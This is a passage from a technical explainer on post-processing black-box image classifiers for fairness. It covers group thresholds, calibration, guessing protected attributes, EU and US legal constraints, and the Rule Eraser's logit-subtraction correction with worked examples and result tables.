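| Men, threshold 0.50 | 40% | 1% |
| Men, threshold 0.21 | 84% | 4% |
| Men, threshold 0.20 | 85% | 5% |

Lowering the men's threshold to 0.20 makes blond men and blond women equally likely to be recognized as blond. Hardt and colleagues call this *equal opportunity*, and two fixed thresholds are enough to achieve it. *Equalized odds* also requires equal error rates among dark-haired people, but those rates are still 5% for men and 10% for women.

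To close the remaining gap, the user sets the men's threshold at 0.21 and then changes one in 16 of the classifier's "dark" answers for men to "blond", chosen at random. Recognition of blond men rises from 84% to 85%, and the error rate for dark-haired men rises from 4% to 10%. Both genders now have the same rates, but only because the user has deliberately mislabelled some dark-haired men.

Suppose the user has images of 100 blond and 5,000 dark-haired men. The original threshold produces 110 errors on them, equal opportunity produces 265, and this version of equalized odds produces 515. Ordinary accuracy for men falls from 97.8% to 94.8% and then to 89.9%. This version keeps the women's threshold at 0.5, but the full method searches all the pairs of rates that both genders can reach and picks the one with the lowest expected loss, so the result depends on how heavily the user weights each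 kind of error.

To see which pairs are within reach, write $R$ for the score, $A$ for the bias attribute and $Y$ for the class, with $Y=1$ for blond. As the threshold $t$ varies, the two rates for attribute value $a$ trace a curve:

$$C_a(t)=\big(\Pr\{R>t\mid A=a,Y=0\},\ \Pr\{R>t\mid A=a,Y=1\}\big).$$

The user can also reach the points between the curve and the diagonal of pure guessing by choosing at random between two thresholds. Equalized odds requires one point that is reachable for every value of $a$, so the group with the lowest curve, women in the example, limits the choice. The classifier separates blond from dark-haired men quite well, but 0.5 was a bad threshold for them. Group thresholds work best in cases like this. If the classifier gave blond and dark-haired men the same scores, no threshold could separate them.

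A user who sees only the winning class can also apply the method, but with much poorer results. The user solves a linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and constraints) to choose four probabilities of answering "blond", one for each combination of gender and original answer. In the example, raising accuracy on blond men to 85% would mean changing a random three quarters of the men's "dark" answers to "blond", which would mislabel about 75% of dark-haired men. The alternative is to change a random 53% of the women's "blond" answers to "dark", which would lower accuracy on blond women to 40%, the same as for blond men.

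Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, tested randomized thresholds on images. They rescale the score to $f(x)$, which runs from −1 to 1, and give group $k$ its own cut-off $c_k$. The probability of a positive answer is then

$$h(x)=\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ (f(x)-c_k)/\gamma\}\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the width of the zone in which chance decides. Their task was the "attractive" label in CelebA, and their aim was demographic parity between men and women. For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the difference in positive answers fell from 43 points to 1. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 71.3%, or to 65.9% with a version of the older method by Hardt and colleagues. Some loss was unavoidable, because the labels themselves differ by 33 points between men and women, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of equalized odds.

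The experiment also shows why randomness matters for neural networks. A competing method without it left a gap of 8 points, or 15 points when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Most of the networks' scores were close to 0% or 100%, so moving a fixed threshold slightly changes either almost no answers or a large batch of them.

Adjusting thresholds changes decisions but not the features the classifier uses. Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues (2025) point out in *DetoxAI* that this whole family of corrections has this limit. Equalizing error rates also doesn't show why they were unequal. Hardt and colleagues show that, as with the rival causal accounts described earlier, the statistics can be identical whether the best score uses the protected attribute directly or only a feature that determines the outcome. So a gap between blond men and blond women might come from the classifier's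 use of gender or from men's shorter hair, and the thresholds would be the same either way.

### Keeping the probabilities meaningful

Some users need a probability they can act on as well as a decision. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 60% of the images scored 60% belong to the class. This should hold for men and women separately. Otherwise, a doctor who reads "60%" has to know the patient's sex to interpret it.

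Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that calibration conflicts with equalized odds. Let $\mu$ be the share of a group's members who are positive, its *base rate*. Let $c_{fp}$ be the average score of the group's negatives, and $c_{fn}$ the average shortfall from 100% among its positives. A calibrated score satisfies

$$c_{fn}=\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,c_{fp}.$$

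The error rates of two groups with different base rates therefore lie on different lines through the origin. The lines meet only where both error rates are zero, so a calibrated classifier can satisfy equalized odds only if it is perfect.

What remains possible is to equalize one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two. Pleiss and colleagues do it by withholding information from the better-served group: for a random share $\alpha$ of its members, the program returns the base rate instead of the score. If $g_1$ is the error of the worse-served group, $g_2$ that of the better-served group, and $g_2^{\mu}$ the error from giving everyone in the better-served group its base rate, then

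$$\alpha=\frac{g_1-g_2}{g_2^{\mu}-g_2}.$$

Suppose a quarter of the women are blond, and the average shortfall is 0.20 for blond women and 0.50 for blond men. Giving every woman a score of 25% would raise the shortfall for blond women to 0.75, so matching the men's 0.50 requires $\alpha = 0.30/0.55$. About 55% of the women then receive a score of 25% regardless of their photograph. The average score of dark-haired women rises from 0.07 to 0.17, which widens the gap between them and dark-haired men.

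The method does not help the blond men, because it changes predictions only for the other group. It therefore cannot raise worst-group accuracy and is close to useless against a spurious correlation. Pleiss and colleagues are critical of it too, but argue that no calibrated alternative has lower error if the classifier for the worse-served group cannot improve. The correction was impossible on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, because matching the false-positive errors would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than simply predicting their base rate.

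### More than two classes

With more classes, the user needs a table of probabilities for each value of the attribute. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, write $Z^a$ for the classifier's confusion matrix in group $a$, which gives the share of each true class that receives each answer. The correction is a second matrix $P^a$, with the probability of each new answer given each old one. The corrected confusion matrix is their product,

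$$W^a=P^aZ^a,$$

and a linear program picks the $P^a$ that make the $W^a$ equal at the lowest cost. The final answer has to come from a random draw. Always taking the likeliest new answer can simply reproduce the original predictions.

The number of probabilities grows quickly. Ten digits in ten colours would need 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 of them, and the calibration set has to supply the statistics for all the groups. Putzel and Lee's tests on real data were much smaller, with three to five classes and an attribute with two values, and all four datasets were tabular. On the data used to fit the correction, the disparity between groups vanished every time. On held-out data it rose in three cases out of four:

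| Dataset | Records | Disparity before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 0.11 → 0.01 | 88% → 83% |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 93% → 82% |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 0.07 → 0.16 | 74% → 61% |
| Weight category | 1,490 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 78% → 41% |

Anyone who fits group-specific rules on a few hundred images should therefore check them on images the fit has not used.

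Newer versions keep the same basic design. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose a target point under each group's ROC curve and change as few decisions as possible to reach it. On two tabular datasets, they approximately satisfied three fairness conditions at once with little loss of accuracy.

All these rules require both the classifier's output and the bias attribute. A photograph with a score of 0.3 is classified as blond if it shows a man and as dark if it shows a woman, so the rule cannot be applied without knowing the gender. Using the men's threshold for everyone would not help, because it would also label many more dark-haired women as blond.

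### Guessing the attribute

The obvious remedy is a second classifier that predicts the attribute from the image. Its training images must have bias labels, but they don't need class labels and can come from a different dataset.

How much damage do wrong guesses do? In the example, the right threshold recognises 85% of blond men and the wrong one 40%. If the guess is right nine times in ten, and the errors have nothing to do with the hair classifier's scores, the result is

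$$0.9\times 85\%+0.1\times 40\%=80.5\%.$$

That preserves nine tenths of the improvement, but the figure depends on the condition about the scores. A wrong guess hurts only the 45% of blond men whose scores lie between 0.20 and 0.50. If all the wrong guesses fall on these men, recognition drops to 75%, and if none do, it stays at 85%. The second case is plausible, because a man whom the guesser labels a woman may also look less male to the hair classifier and so score high enough anyway. But a blurred photograph could mislead both networks.

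A bigger worry is that the gender classifier's 90% accuracy is an average over all images. Blond hair in CelebA mostly belongs to women, so a gender classifier trained there can learn to treat it as a sign of being female. It would then make most of its mistakes on blond men, the group the correction is meant to help. If it recognised only 60% of them as men, the rate would be 67%. Its accuracy therefore has to be measured in each group, which requires some images labelled for both hair colour and gender.

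Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a milder version of the problem. The attribute is unreliable in the calibration set but correct for each new case. They prove that the method of Hardt and colleagues still never increases the gap between the groups, within either class, under two conditions:

- Among cases with the same class and true attribute, errors in the recorded attribute are independent of the classifier's predictions.
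- Within each class, the error rates for the two attribute values add up to at most 100%, and neither reaches 100% alone.

The second condition is very easy to meet. Random errors make the groups look more alike than they are, so the method corrects in the right direction but too little. The method is more sensitive to violations of the first condition, and Awasthi and colleagues give counterexamples in which a moderate violation widens the gap.

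Their experiments, on tabular data, are consistent with this. To correct predictions of drug use, they inferred gender from two personality scores, with a 40% error rate. For amphetamines, the gap between men and women still fell from 0.085 to 0.076 among users and from 0.106 to 0.065 among non-users. For cannabis, it rose from 0.052 to 0.073 among non-users, which they attribute to the small sample. In another test, they corrupted the attribute only in records the classifier had misclassified. On an income dataset, the gap then grew sharply even at moderate levels of corruption.

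Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, deal with the harder case, in which the true attribute is never available alongside the class. The actual gap is then impossible to compute, but they derive the largest value it could have. If the guesser errs equally often in both directions, their bound for the positive class simplifies to

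$$|\hat\alpha_1-\hat\alpha_0|+\frac{U}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\hat r_1}+\frac{1}{\hat r_0}\right).$$

Here $\hat\alpha_i$ is the share of positives in guessed group $i$ that the classifier classifies correctly, $\hat r_i$ is the share of all images that are positive and in that guessed group, and $U$ is the guesser's error rate.

They tried this on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with a classifier for abnormal findings and a second network that guessed the patient's sex with an error rate of 2.3%. Before correction, they could guarantee that the true-positive rates of men and women differed by no more than about 0.10. A correction designed to minimize this bound lowered it to 0.06. Equalizing the rates between the guessed sexes gave a weaker guarantee, because the second network erred about twice as often in one direction as in the other. In a simulation with all the errors in one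 direction, equalizing the rates raised the worst case for false positives above the uncorrected classifier's.

CheXpert records sex, so the researchers could measure the true gap. The simple correction left a smaller gap than their method did, although their method gave the better guarantee. Their method is for someone who has to prove a limit on the gap, and it slightly reduces accuracy.

The guarantee fails for rare groups. Blond men are 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so with a guesser that is wrong 2% of the time, the second term of the bound alone exceeds 1. The bound is then uninformative, because a gap can never exceed 1. The theorem also requires that the share of all images wrongly assigned to a gender be at most half the share of the smallest group with that gender. For blond men, that limit is about 0.4% of all images, and the sex guesser for X-rays was not accurate enough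 to meet it.

A model that guesses a person's group usually returns a probability, and simply choosing one group's threshold discards that information. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that when the group is unknown, the best correction gives each case its own threshold, shifted by a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group. A face that could be either gender then gets a threshold between the two. The patch model in the next section infers the group in a similar way without naming it.

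### A learned multiplier

Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, skip the separate guess. Their method, ratio-based model debiasing, trains a small network $r$ that looks at the input $x$ and returns a number by which to multiply the black-box logit:

$$g(x)=\sigma\big(r(x)\,f_{\text{logit}}(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a probability. A multiplier of 1 leaves the score alone. A positive multiplier changes only the confidence, so reversing a decision takes a negative one. For example, a logit of −1.5 (18%) times −0.5 becomes 0.75 (68%).

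Training balances three aims: the new scores should predict the class, the multipliers should stay near 1, and $r$ should produce corrected logits from which a third network, the adversary, cannot predict the bias attribute. Training the adversary requires bias labels, so every training example must have a bias label as well as a class label. New cases need neither label, and in that respect the method suits someone with a labelled calibration set and unlabelled images to come.

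Di Gennaro and colleagues have not tested their method on images, however. They used two tabular datasets, law school records and COMPAS, with a logistic regression as the black box and demographic parity between races as the target. They describe a version for equalized odds but did not build it. Their method changed fewer decisions than its competitors at similar accuracy and fairness. It matched or beat the one competing method that also works without the attribute at test time, and did worse than the best method that uses it. For photographs, $r$ would have to infer the bias attribute from pixels, and these results don't show how many labelled images that would take.

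This type of correction can also change predictions in the wrong direction. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a vendor's system that flags students who may need help. The researchers could not query the vendor's model with altered records, so they trained a substitute and used it to estimate how each prediction would change if the student's background were different. The correction program treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one and replaced predictions for the members who seemed most affected. As a result, another 4% of international students dropped off the list that advisers see. Users have to specify which error is harmful before running such a program.

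### What the law allows

The following concerns, including the legal ones, apply when the bias attribute describes a person, not when it is the background of a bird photo or a tag on an X-ray. A user may record or guess those freely, and a model that guesses something as plain as a tag may be nearly perfect.

In the European Union, Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and re-use, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The duty to delete is easier to meet with methods that use bias labels only for calibration than with a threshold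 that needs the attribute for every new person.

The paragraph refers to providers, so a hospital that only uses a vendor's classifier cannot simply rely on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rule to a new Article 4a that would also cover deployers and systems outside the high-risk category. The current consolidated text of the Act shows which wording applies. Gender is not a special category of data, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to it.

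Guessing a person's group raises a separate problem, because Article 5(1)(g) of the Act bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender or age. The article makes an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which may cover a calibration set, but guessing the race of each new face to pick a threshold comes very close to what the article prohibits.

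The United States has no general federal rule on such corrections, and the rules vary by field. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a video-interview classifier counts as such a test, a separate threshold for men is illegal even if it equalizes error rates, and inferring sex instead of asking for it is unlikely to change that. In lending, Regulation B bars creditors from considering the same characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. An American lender therefore could not ordinarily use the method of Hardt and colleagues, which they illustrated with credit scores.

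## Subtracting the bias from the classifier's scores

A separate threshold for each group works only if someone knows or guesses the group of every new image. The Inference-Time Rule Eraser, developed by Zhang and colleagues, builds that guess into the correction. A small extra network, the patch model, predicts from each new image how much the bias attribute alone shifts the deployed classifier's scores, and the user subtracts that shift. New images need no bias labels, but every calibration image needs both a class label and a bias label. The classifier must also return scores, not just the name of the winning class.

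### Deriving the rule

Alavi's voting model shows why subtraction could work. In the earlier example, the core feature's vote is 2.20 and the shortcut's is 2.94. When only the core feature favors the correct class, that class gets a logit of 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, or a probability of about 32%. Without the shortcut's vote, the logit would be 2.20 and the probability 90%. A user who knew the size of that vote could remove it from the score without changing the classifier.

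Zhang and colleagues derive a general version of this from Bayes' theorem. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its class, $b$ the value of its bias attribute and $k$ the number of classes. In the data that the classifier learned from,

$$p(y=j\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y=j,b)}{p(x\mid b)}\;p(y=j\mid b).$$

The left side omits $b$ because the derivation assumes that the image determines it, as when a photograph of a man shows that he is a man. The fraction measures how typical the image is of class $j$ among images with the same bias attribute. For example, it measures how much better a photograph fits blond men than men in general. The last factor is the share of class $j$ among images with that attribute. It introduces the spurious correlation, since very few of the men in CelebA are blond.

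Now imagine a fair dataset in which each group looks exactly as before, but all classes are equally common for every value of the bias attribute. With a hat for probabilities in this dataset,

$$\hat p(y=j\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y=j,b)}{\hat p(x\mid b)}\cdot\frac1k.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the term that describes how the group looks:

$$\hat p(y=j\mid x)=p(y=j\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{k\,p(y=j\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid b)}{\hat p(x\mid b)}.$$

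Neither $k$ nor the last fraction depends on the class $j$, so both disappear when the user rescales the results to add up to 1. If $\phi_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$, the corrected score is

$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{\exp\big(\log\phi_j-\log p(y=j\mid b)\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp\big(\log\phi_i-\log p(y=i\mid b)\big)}.$$

The user takes the log of each score, subtracts the log of the class's probability given the bias attribute, and turns the results back into probabilities.

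### Older forms of the same subtraction

Researchers had long used this subtraction on *long-tailed* data, in which a few classes have most of the images. As *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) recounts, Menon and colleagues shift the logit of each class according to its frequency in the training data, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies the idea to photographs of snakes, where the commonest species has 6,472 training images and the rarest has five. The predicted species is the one with the largest value of

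$$f(x)_y-\tau\log\pi_y,$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the logit, $\pi_y$ is the species' share of the training images, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\tau=1$, the rarest species gains about 7.2 on the commonest. Replacing $\pi_y$ with $p(y\mid b)$ gives the rule of Zhang and colleagues.

The step from rare classes to spurious correlations also came earlier. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, took small photographs of ten kinds of object and made 95% of the training images colour for five of the classes and 95% greyscale for the other five. They trained a network with 20 outputs, one for each combination of class and colour type, and divided each output by the share of that combination in the training data:

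$$P_{\text{new}}(y,b\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{train}}(y,b\mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,b)}.$$

Adding the colour and greyscale values for each class then gives the class scores. On a balanced test set, this method reached 90.3% accuracy, against 88.5% for an ordinary classifier. Adding the outputs without dividing first gave only 87.3%, so the improvement came from the division, not the extra outputs. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) similarly subtracts the log of each group's share from the logits of a group classifier, then combines the groups that belong to the same class.

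Someone with a vendor's hair classifier cannot do this. The classifier has outputs for "blond" and "dark" but none for "blond man", and the vendor may not disclose how many blond men were in the training data.

Subtracting even the true frequencies might be wrong, because a network can learn a stronger or weaker correlation than the one in the data. For long-tailed data, *Prior2Posterior* (2024) measures the network's bias towards each class by averaging its output probabilities over many images, then divides by that average instead of the class frequencies. This added 0.2 to 1.3 points to the accuracy of existing classifiers on two long-tailed datasets. Zhang and colleagues also estimate the bias from the classifier's outputs, but separately for each value of the bias attribute.

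### Estimating what to subtract

Ideally, the user would send the classifier a photograph of a man that doesn't reveal his hair colour. The scores for that photograph would show the effect of gender alone. Such a photograph is difficult to produce, so Zhang and colleagues simulate one by averaging.

The argument uses the network's embeddings, although the user never needs access to them. Let $h(x)$ be the embedding of an image and $f$ the final linear layer, which turns embeddings into logits. For a calibration image $x$, let $J(x)$ be a set containing one image from each of the other classes, all with the same bias label as $x$. The average of the $k$ embeddings of $x$ and the images in $J(x)$ should not favour any class, but it still contains whatever the images have in common. For hair colour, this means averaging the embeddings of a blond man and a dark-haired man.

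Because $f$ is linear, averaging the embeddings and then computing logits gives the same result as averaging the logits. The classifier's log scores can replace the logits, since for any one image the two differ only by a constant, which the softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities) ignores. This gives an estimate that needs nothing but scores:

$$p(y\mid b)\approx\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac1k\Big[\log\mathcal M(x)+\sum_{x'\in J(x)}\log\mathcal M(x')\Big]\right).$$

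A single odd or mislabelled photograph could distort the result, so Zhang and colleagues average the log scores of several images from each of the other classes. Two formulas in their paper apply the factor $1/k$ only to the first term, but it has to apply to the whole sum, as it does in the step before, to give an average.

The estimate requires at least one calibration image in every group. Ten digits in ten colours make 100 groups, most of them rare by design.

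### A worked example with two men

Suppose the classifier gives a blond man a score of 0.30 for "blond" and a dark-haired man 0.01. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it calls both dark-haired. Their logits are −0.85 and −4.60, which average −2.72. Converted back to a probability, that average gives an estimated effect of being male of a 6.2% chance of "blond" and a 93.8% chance of "dark".

The corrected score of the blond man is

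$$\frac{0.30/0.0617}{0.30/0.0617+0.70/0.9383}\approx 0.867,$$

and the same calculation gives the dark-haired man 0.133. The classifier now gets both right.

A man's corrected score exceeds one half exactly when

$$\frac{\phi}{0.0617}>\frac{1-\phi}{0.9383},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad \phi>0.0617.$$

The correction therefore moves the threshold for men from 0.5 to 0.062. If a blond woman scores 0.95 and a dark-haired woman 0.10, the same steps raise the threshold for women to 0.59. With two classes, the Rule Eraser in effect applies a separate threshold to each group, with the group inferred from the image.

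Giving all men the same correction doesn't change the order of their scores. Like any such threshold, the correction can therefore help blond men only if the classifier already scores most of them higher than dark-haired men.

With more than two classes, the correction becomes more useful than a threshold because it shifts each class's log score separately. For ten digits in ten colours, it uses 100 shifts, compared with 1,000 probabilities in Putzel and Lee's method. The corrected output is also still a score, so the user doesn't have to draw random numbers to get a decision.

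### The patch model

The averages above depend on each image's class and bias label, which the user has only for the calibration set. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the patch model $\mathcal G$ to predict the averages from the image alone. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the patch model's output and the estimate for each calibration image. The patch model is an 18-layer ResNet-18, while the deployed classifier in most of their experiments has 34 layers.

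When a new image arrives, the user runs both networks on it and computes

$$P_{\text{fair}}(y=j\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\log\mathcal M(x)_j-\log\mathcal G(x)_j\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp\big(\log\mathcal M(x)_i-\log\mathcal G(x)_i\big)}.$$

The patch model outputs probabilities for hair color, not gender. It should return about 6% blond and 94% dark for a clearly male face. For a face that could be male or female, its output should fall between the values for men and women. A logit halfway between the two would put the threshold at about 0.24.

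A wrong inference can be worse than no correction. If the patch model treats the blond man in the example as a woman, his score falls from 0.30 to 0.23. This is a risk when the calibration set has the same skew as the training data, because the patch model can then mistake blond men for women, as a gender classifier can.

The training targets have a subtler problem, because each calibration image's target includes the image's own logit with a weight of $1/k$, or one half for two classes. Suppose another blond man scores 0.60 because the lighting is better. Averaged with the same dark-haired man, he gets a target of 0.11 instead of 0.062, although the two blond men do not differ in gender. A patch model that learns to predict such differences will subtract some of the hair evidence along with the effect of gender. Giving all men in the calibration set the same average target would avoid this.

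Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that their patch models detect the intended features. On UrbanCars, they used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For the deployed classifier, the highlights covered the car, the background and the second object. For each patch model, they fell on the feature it was trained on, either the background or the second object. These maps are only illustrations, but they are consistent with the improvement in accuracy on the same dataset.

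The precision of the scores also matters. If the vendor rounds to whole percentages, a displayed score of 1% could stand for anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, a range of about 1.1 in logits. A score of 0% has no logarithm, so the user has to replace it with a small positive number, and the choice of number will affect the averages.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the bias attribute is visible in the image. This is nearly always true of a digit's colour or a tag in the corner of an X-ray, but less often true of gender in a blurred face. If the image is consistent with two values of the attribute, the exact correction depends on the probability of every combination of class and attribute. The 20-output network of Wang, Qinami and colleagues provides those probabilities, but an ordinary classifier does not, so a correction based on an intermediate output from the patch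 model is only approximate.

Each group also has to look the same in the training data and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) works out what happens to the older, class-frequency version of the rule without this assumption. The corrected logit becomes

$$z_j-\log P_s(y=j)-\log\zeta_{s-t}(j),$$

where $z_j$ is the original logit, $P_s(y=j)$ is the share of class $j$ in the training data, and $\zeta_{s-t}(j)$ reflects how the appearance of class $j$ differs between training and use. The same reasoning gives the Rule Eraser an extra term for each combination of class and attribute, which a user cannot compute from the scores. The term cancels if it is the same for every class. So a new camera that changes photographs of blond and dark-haired men in the same way may do little harm, while one that makes blond hair look darker would require a different correction.

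This assumption can fail for rare groups even if nothing changes after deployment. A classifier can fit almost every training image of a blond man and still misclassify most new ones, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did. The calibration images therefore must not come from the classifier's training data. If they did, the blond men among them would have scores close to 1, and most of the bias would not show up in the averages.

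A third assumption concerns the fair dataset, in which all classes are equally common. Removing the link between hair and gender requires only that the share of blond people be the same for men and women. It doesn't require that share to be one half. If the user expects a share $q_j$ of class $j$ in both groups, the rule becomes

$$\hat\phi_j\;\propto\;\phi_j\,\frac{q_j}{p(y=j\mid b)}.$$

With 15% blond people among both men and women, the blond man's corrected score falls from 0.867 to 0.535, the dark-haired man's falls from 0.133 to 0.026, and the threshold for men becomes 0.27 instead of 0.062. The original rule is suitable for someone who cares equally about all groups, and average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy both reward it. It is unsuitable for a doctor who wants to know the probability of a disease that few patients have, because the corrected score answers the question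 as if half of them had it. (The cost in ordinary accuracy is a matter for the section on testing.)

The averaging step depends on a further condition, which is easiest to see with two classes. Let $\Lambda(x)$ be the evidence that the image gives for "blond" once the gender is known:

$$\Lambda(x)=\log\frac{p(x\mid \text{blond},b)}{p(x\mid \text{dark},b)}.$$

If the classifier's scores are the true probabilities for its training data, the logit of an image is $\Lambda(x)$ plus the log-odds of being blond given the gender. Averaging over both classes equally then gives

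$$\log\frac{p(\text{blond}\mid b)}{p(\text{dark}\mid b)}+\frac12\Big(\mathbb E[\Lambda\mid\text{blond},b]+\mathbb E[\Lambda\mid\text{dark},b]\Big).$$

The user wants only the first term. The average evidence is positive for blond people and negative for dark-haired people, but the two averages cancel only if they are equal in magnitude.

In Alavi's model, the core feature's contributions cancel when averaged because the feature is right equally often in both classes, so the averaging recovers the shortcut's vote of 2.94 exactly. The contributions may not cancel in the example with two men. Suppose that 2% of the men in the training data were blond, which corresponds to a logit of −3.89. The blond man's hair then contributes 3.04 and the dark-haired man's −0.70. The averaging misses the true value by half their sum, 1.17, and gives −2.72, or 6.2% instead of 2%. Subtracting the true value would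 have given the blond man a corrected score of 0.955 and the dark-haired man 0.331, with a threshold of 0.02.

A threshold of 0.02 may not be better, because the calculation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. Averaging puts the threshold halfway between the typical logits of the two classes, which is sensible if the logits in both classes are about equally spread out. Someone with a labelled calibration set can compare both thresholds on images that neither estimate has used.

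The user can also adjust the strength of the correction. Zhang and colleagues always subtract the patch model's full output, but a user could first multiply it by a factor $\tau$, as in the snake example. With $\tau=0.5$, the threshold for the men would be 0.20. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) presents a method for models whose prior expectations can override what a picture shows. The method learns a separate correction strength for each case and uses development data to decide when to accept the corrected answer and when to keep the original. A similar method could reduce the errors caused by a patch model's uncertain predictions of the attribute, though it would need its own calibration images.

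### Results on single cues

To test the Rule Eraser, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on the training images they had not set aside for calibration, then treated the classifiers as black boxes. The table shows results for ordinarily trained classifiers before and after the correction. UTKFace contains about 20,000 face photographs. The task is to recognise gender, and the bias attribute is ethnicity.

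| Task | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, big nose | 69.48 → 75.14% | 36.45 → 71.52% | 23.26 → 3.72 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 82.39 → 91.54% | 46.13 → 85.64% | 22.06 → 6.24 |
| CelebA, attractive | 76.85 → 78.76% | 66.20 → 75.73% | 20.92 → 2.30 |
| UTKFace, gender | 86.59 → 90.09% | 72.61 → 85.03% | 18.28 → 5.40 |
| Coloured MNIST | 77.90 → 95.88% | 12.91 → 76.35% | 14.46 → 2.50 |
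| ImageNet-B | 61.24 → 75.33% | 26.01 → 49.63% | 13.84 → 6.47 |

The blond-hair result is the most impressive of the face tasks. The corrected classifier correctly classifies at least 85.64% of the people in every group, so its scores must have contained good information about blond men's hair before the correction.

For big noses, average group accuracy rose by 5.66 points, or 22.6 points in total over the four groups. But the group that had been worst gained at least 35 points, so the other three together must have lost at least 12. Such losses are expected, because moving a group's threshold raises accuracy on one class in that group and lowers it on the other.

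Zhang and colleagues built a harder test, ImageNet-B, from ImageNet. They merged its classes into ten broad ones, such as dogs, and paired each with one of ten kinds of visual disturbance, such as snow, fog or pixelation. In each class, 95% of the images have the paired disturbance and the rest have one of the other nine. The correction nearly doubled worst-group accuracy but left it below 50%. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the spurious correlation, because heavy fog makes an animal hard to recognise whatever the classifier has learned.

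The method also worked when the deployed classifier was a vision transformer, an architecture quite different from a ResNet. For big noses, the transformer's worst-group accuracy rose from 11.75% to 63.91% and the gap fell from 27.53 to 3.75. The method also worked when the classifier computed its scores with a sigmoid function instead of a softmax. On two tabular datasets, worst-group accuracy rose from 19.02% to 57.04% for law school admission and from 45.47% to 58.43% for COMPAS.

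Zhang and colleagues also corrected classifiers that had already been trained with one of two debiasing methods. AdvDebias penalises a network if an adversary can recover the bias attribute, and ConDebias uses contrastive learning to remove the attribute from the embeddings. The figures below are worst-group accuracies.

| Deployed classifier | Blond hair | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.13 → 85.64% | 12.91 → 76.35% |
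| AdvDebias | 61.72 → 85.34% | 19.54 → 74.95% |
| ConDebias | 55.05 → 80.33% | 89.12 → 89.88% |
| Trained to recognise the bias attribute too | 38.93 → 88.35% | 11.90 → 57.08% |

On blond hair, correcting an ordinary classifier afterwards worked much better than either kind of special training alone. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a later correction can do as well as training against bias. It splits such training into two steps, the second of which needs only the uncorrected model's predictions and the fairness constraint. Its post-processing method matched the original training methods almost exactly. But on Coloured MNIST, ConDebias reached 89.12% without correction, while the corrected ordinary classifier reached only 76.35%. Someone who can still choose between vendors may gain more from a better-trained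 classifier than from correcting a bad one.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the classifier in the last row of the table more biased by training it to recognise the bias attribute as well. After correction, it was the best of the four on blond hair and the worst on digits. A bias may sometimes be easier to subtract when the classifier represents it clearly, but these figures don't support that as a general rule.

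### Calibrating with other images or fewer of them

The main experiments took the calibration images from the same source as the training and test images, which a customer of a commercial service could rarely do. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the CelebA tasks with a patch model trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a separate collection of face photographs.

| Task | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, calibrated on CelebA | Gap, calibrated on LFW | Worst-group accuracy, calibrated on LFW |
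|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose | 23.26 | 3.72 | 4.33 | 70.36% |
| Blond hair | 22.06 | 6.24 | 6.72 | 84.41% |
| Attractive | 20.92 | 2.30 | 4.57 | 74.67% |

Most of the benefit remained after the change. (For big noses, the gap is 3.72 in the paper's text, the same as in the main experiment, but 4.33 in the table for LFW.) However, both collections are mostly photographs of well-known people, so this is a fairly mild change of source. Calibrating a medical classifier on scans from another hospital could be harder, because the scanner might alter the signs of the disease as well as the cue.

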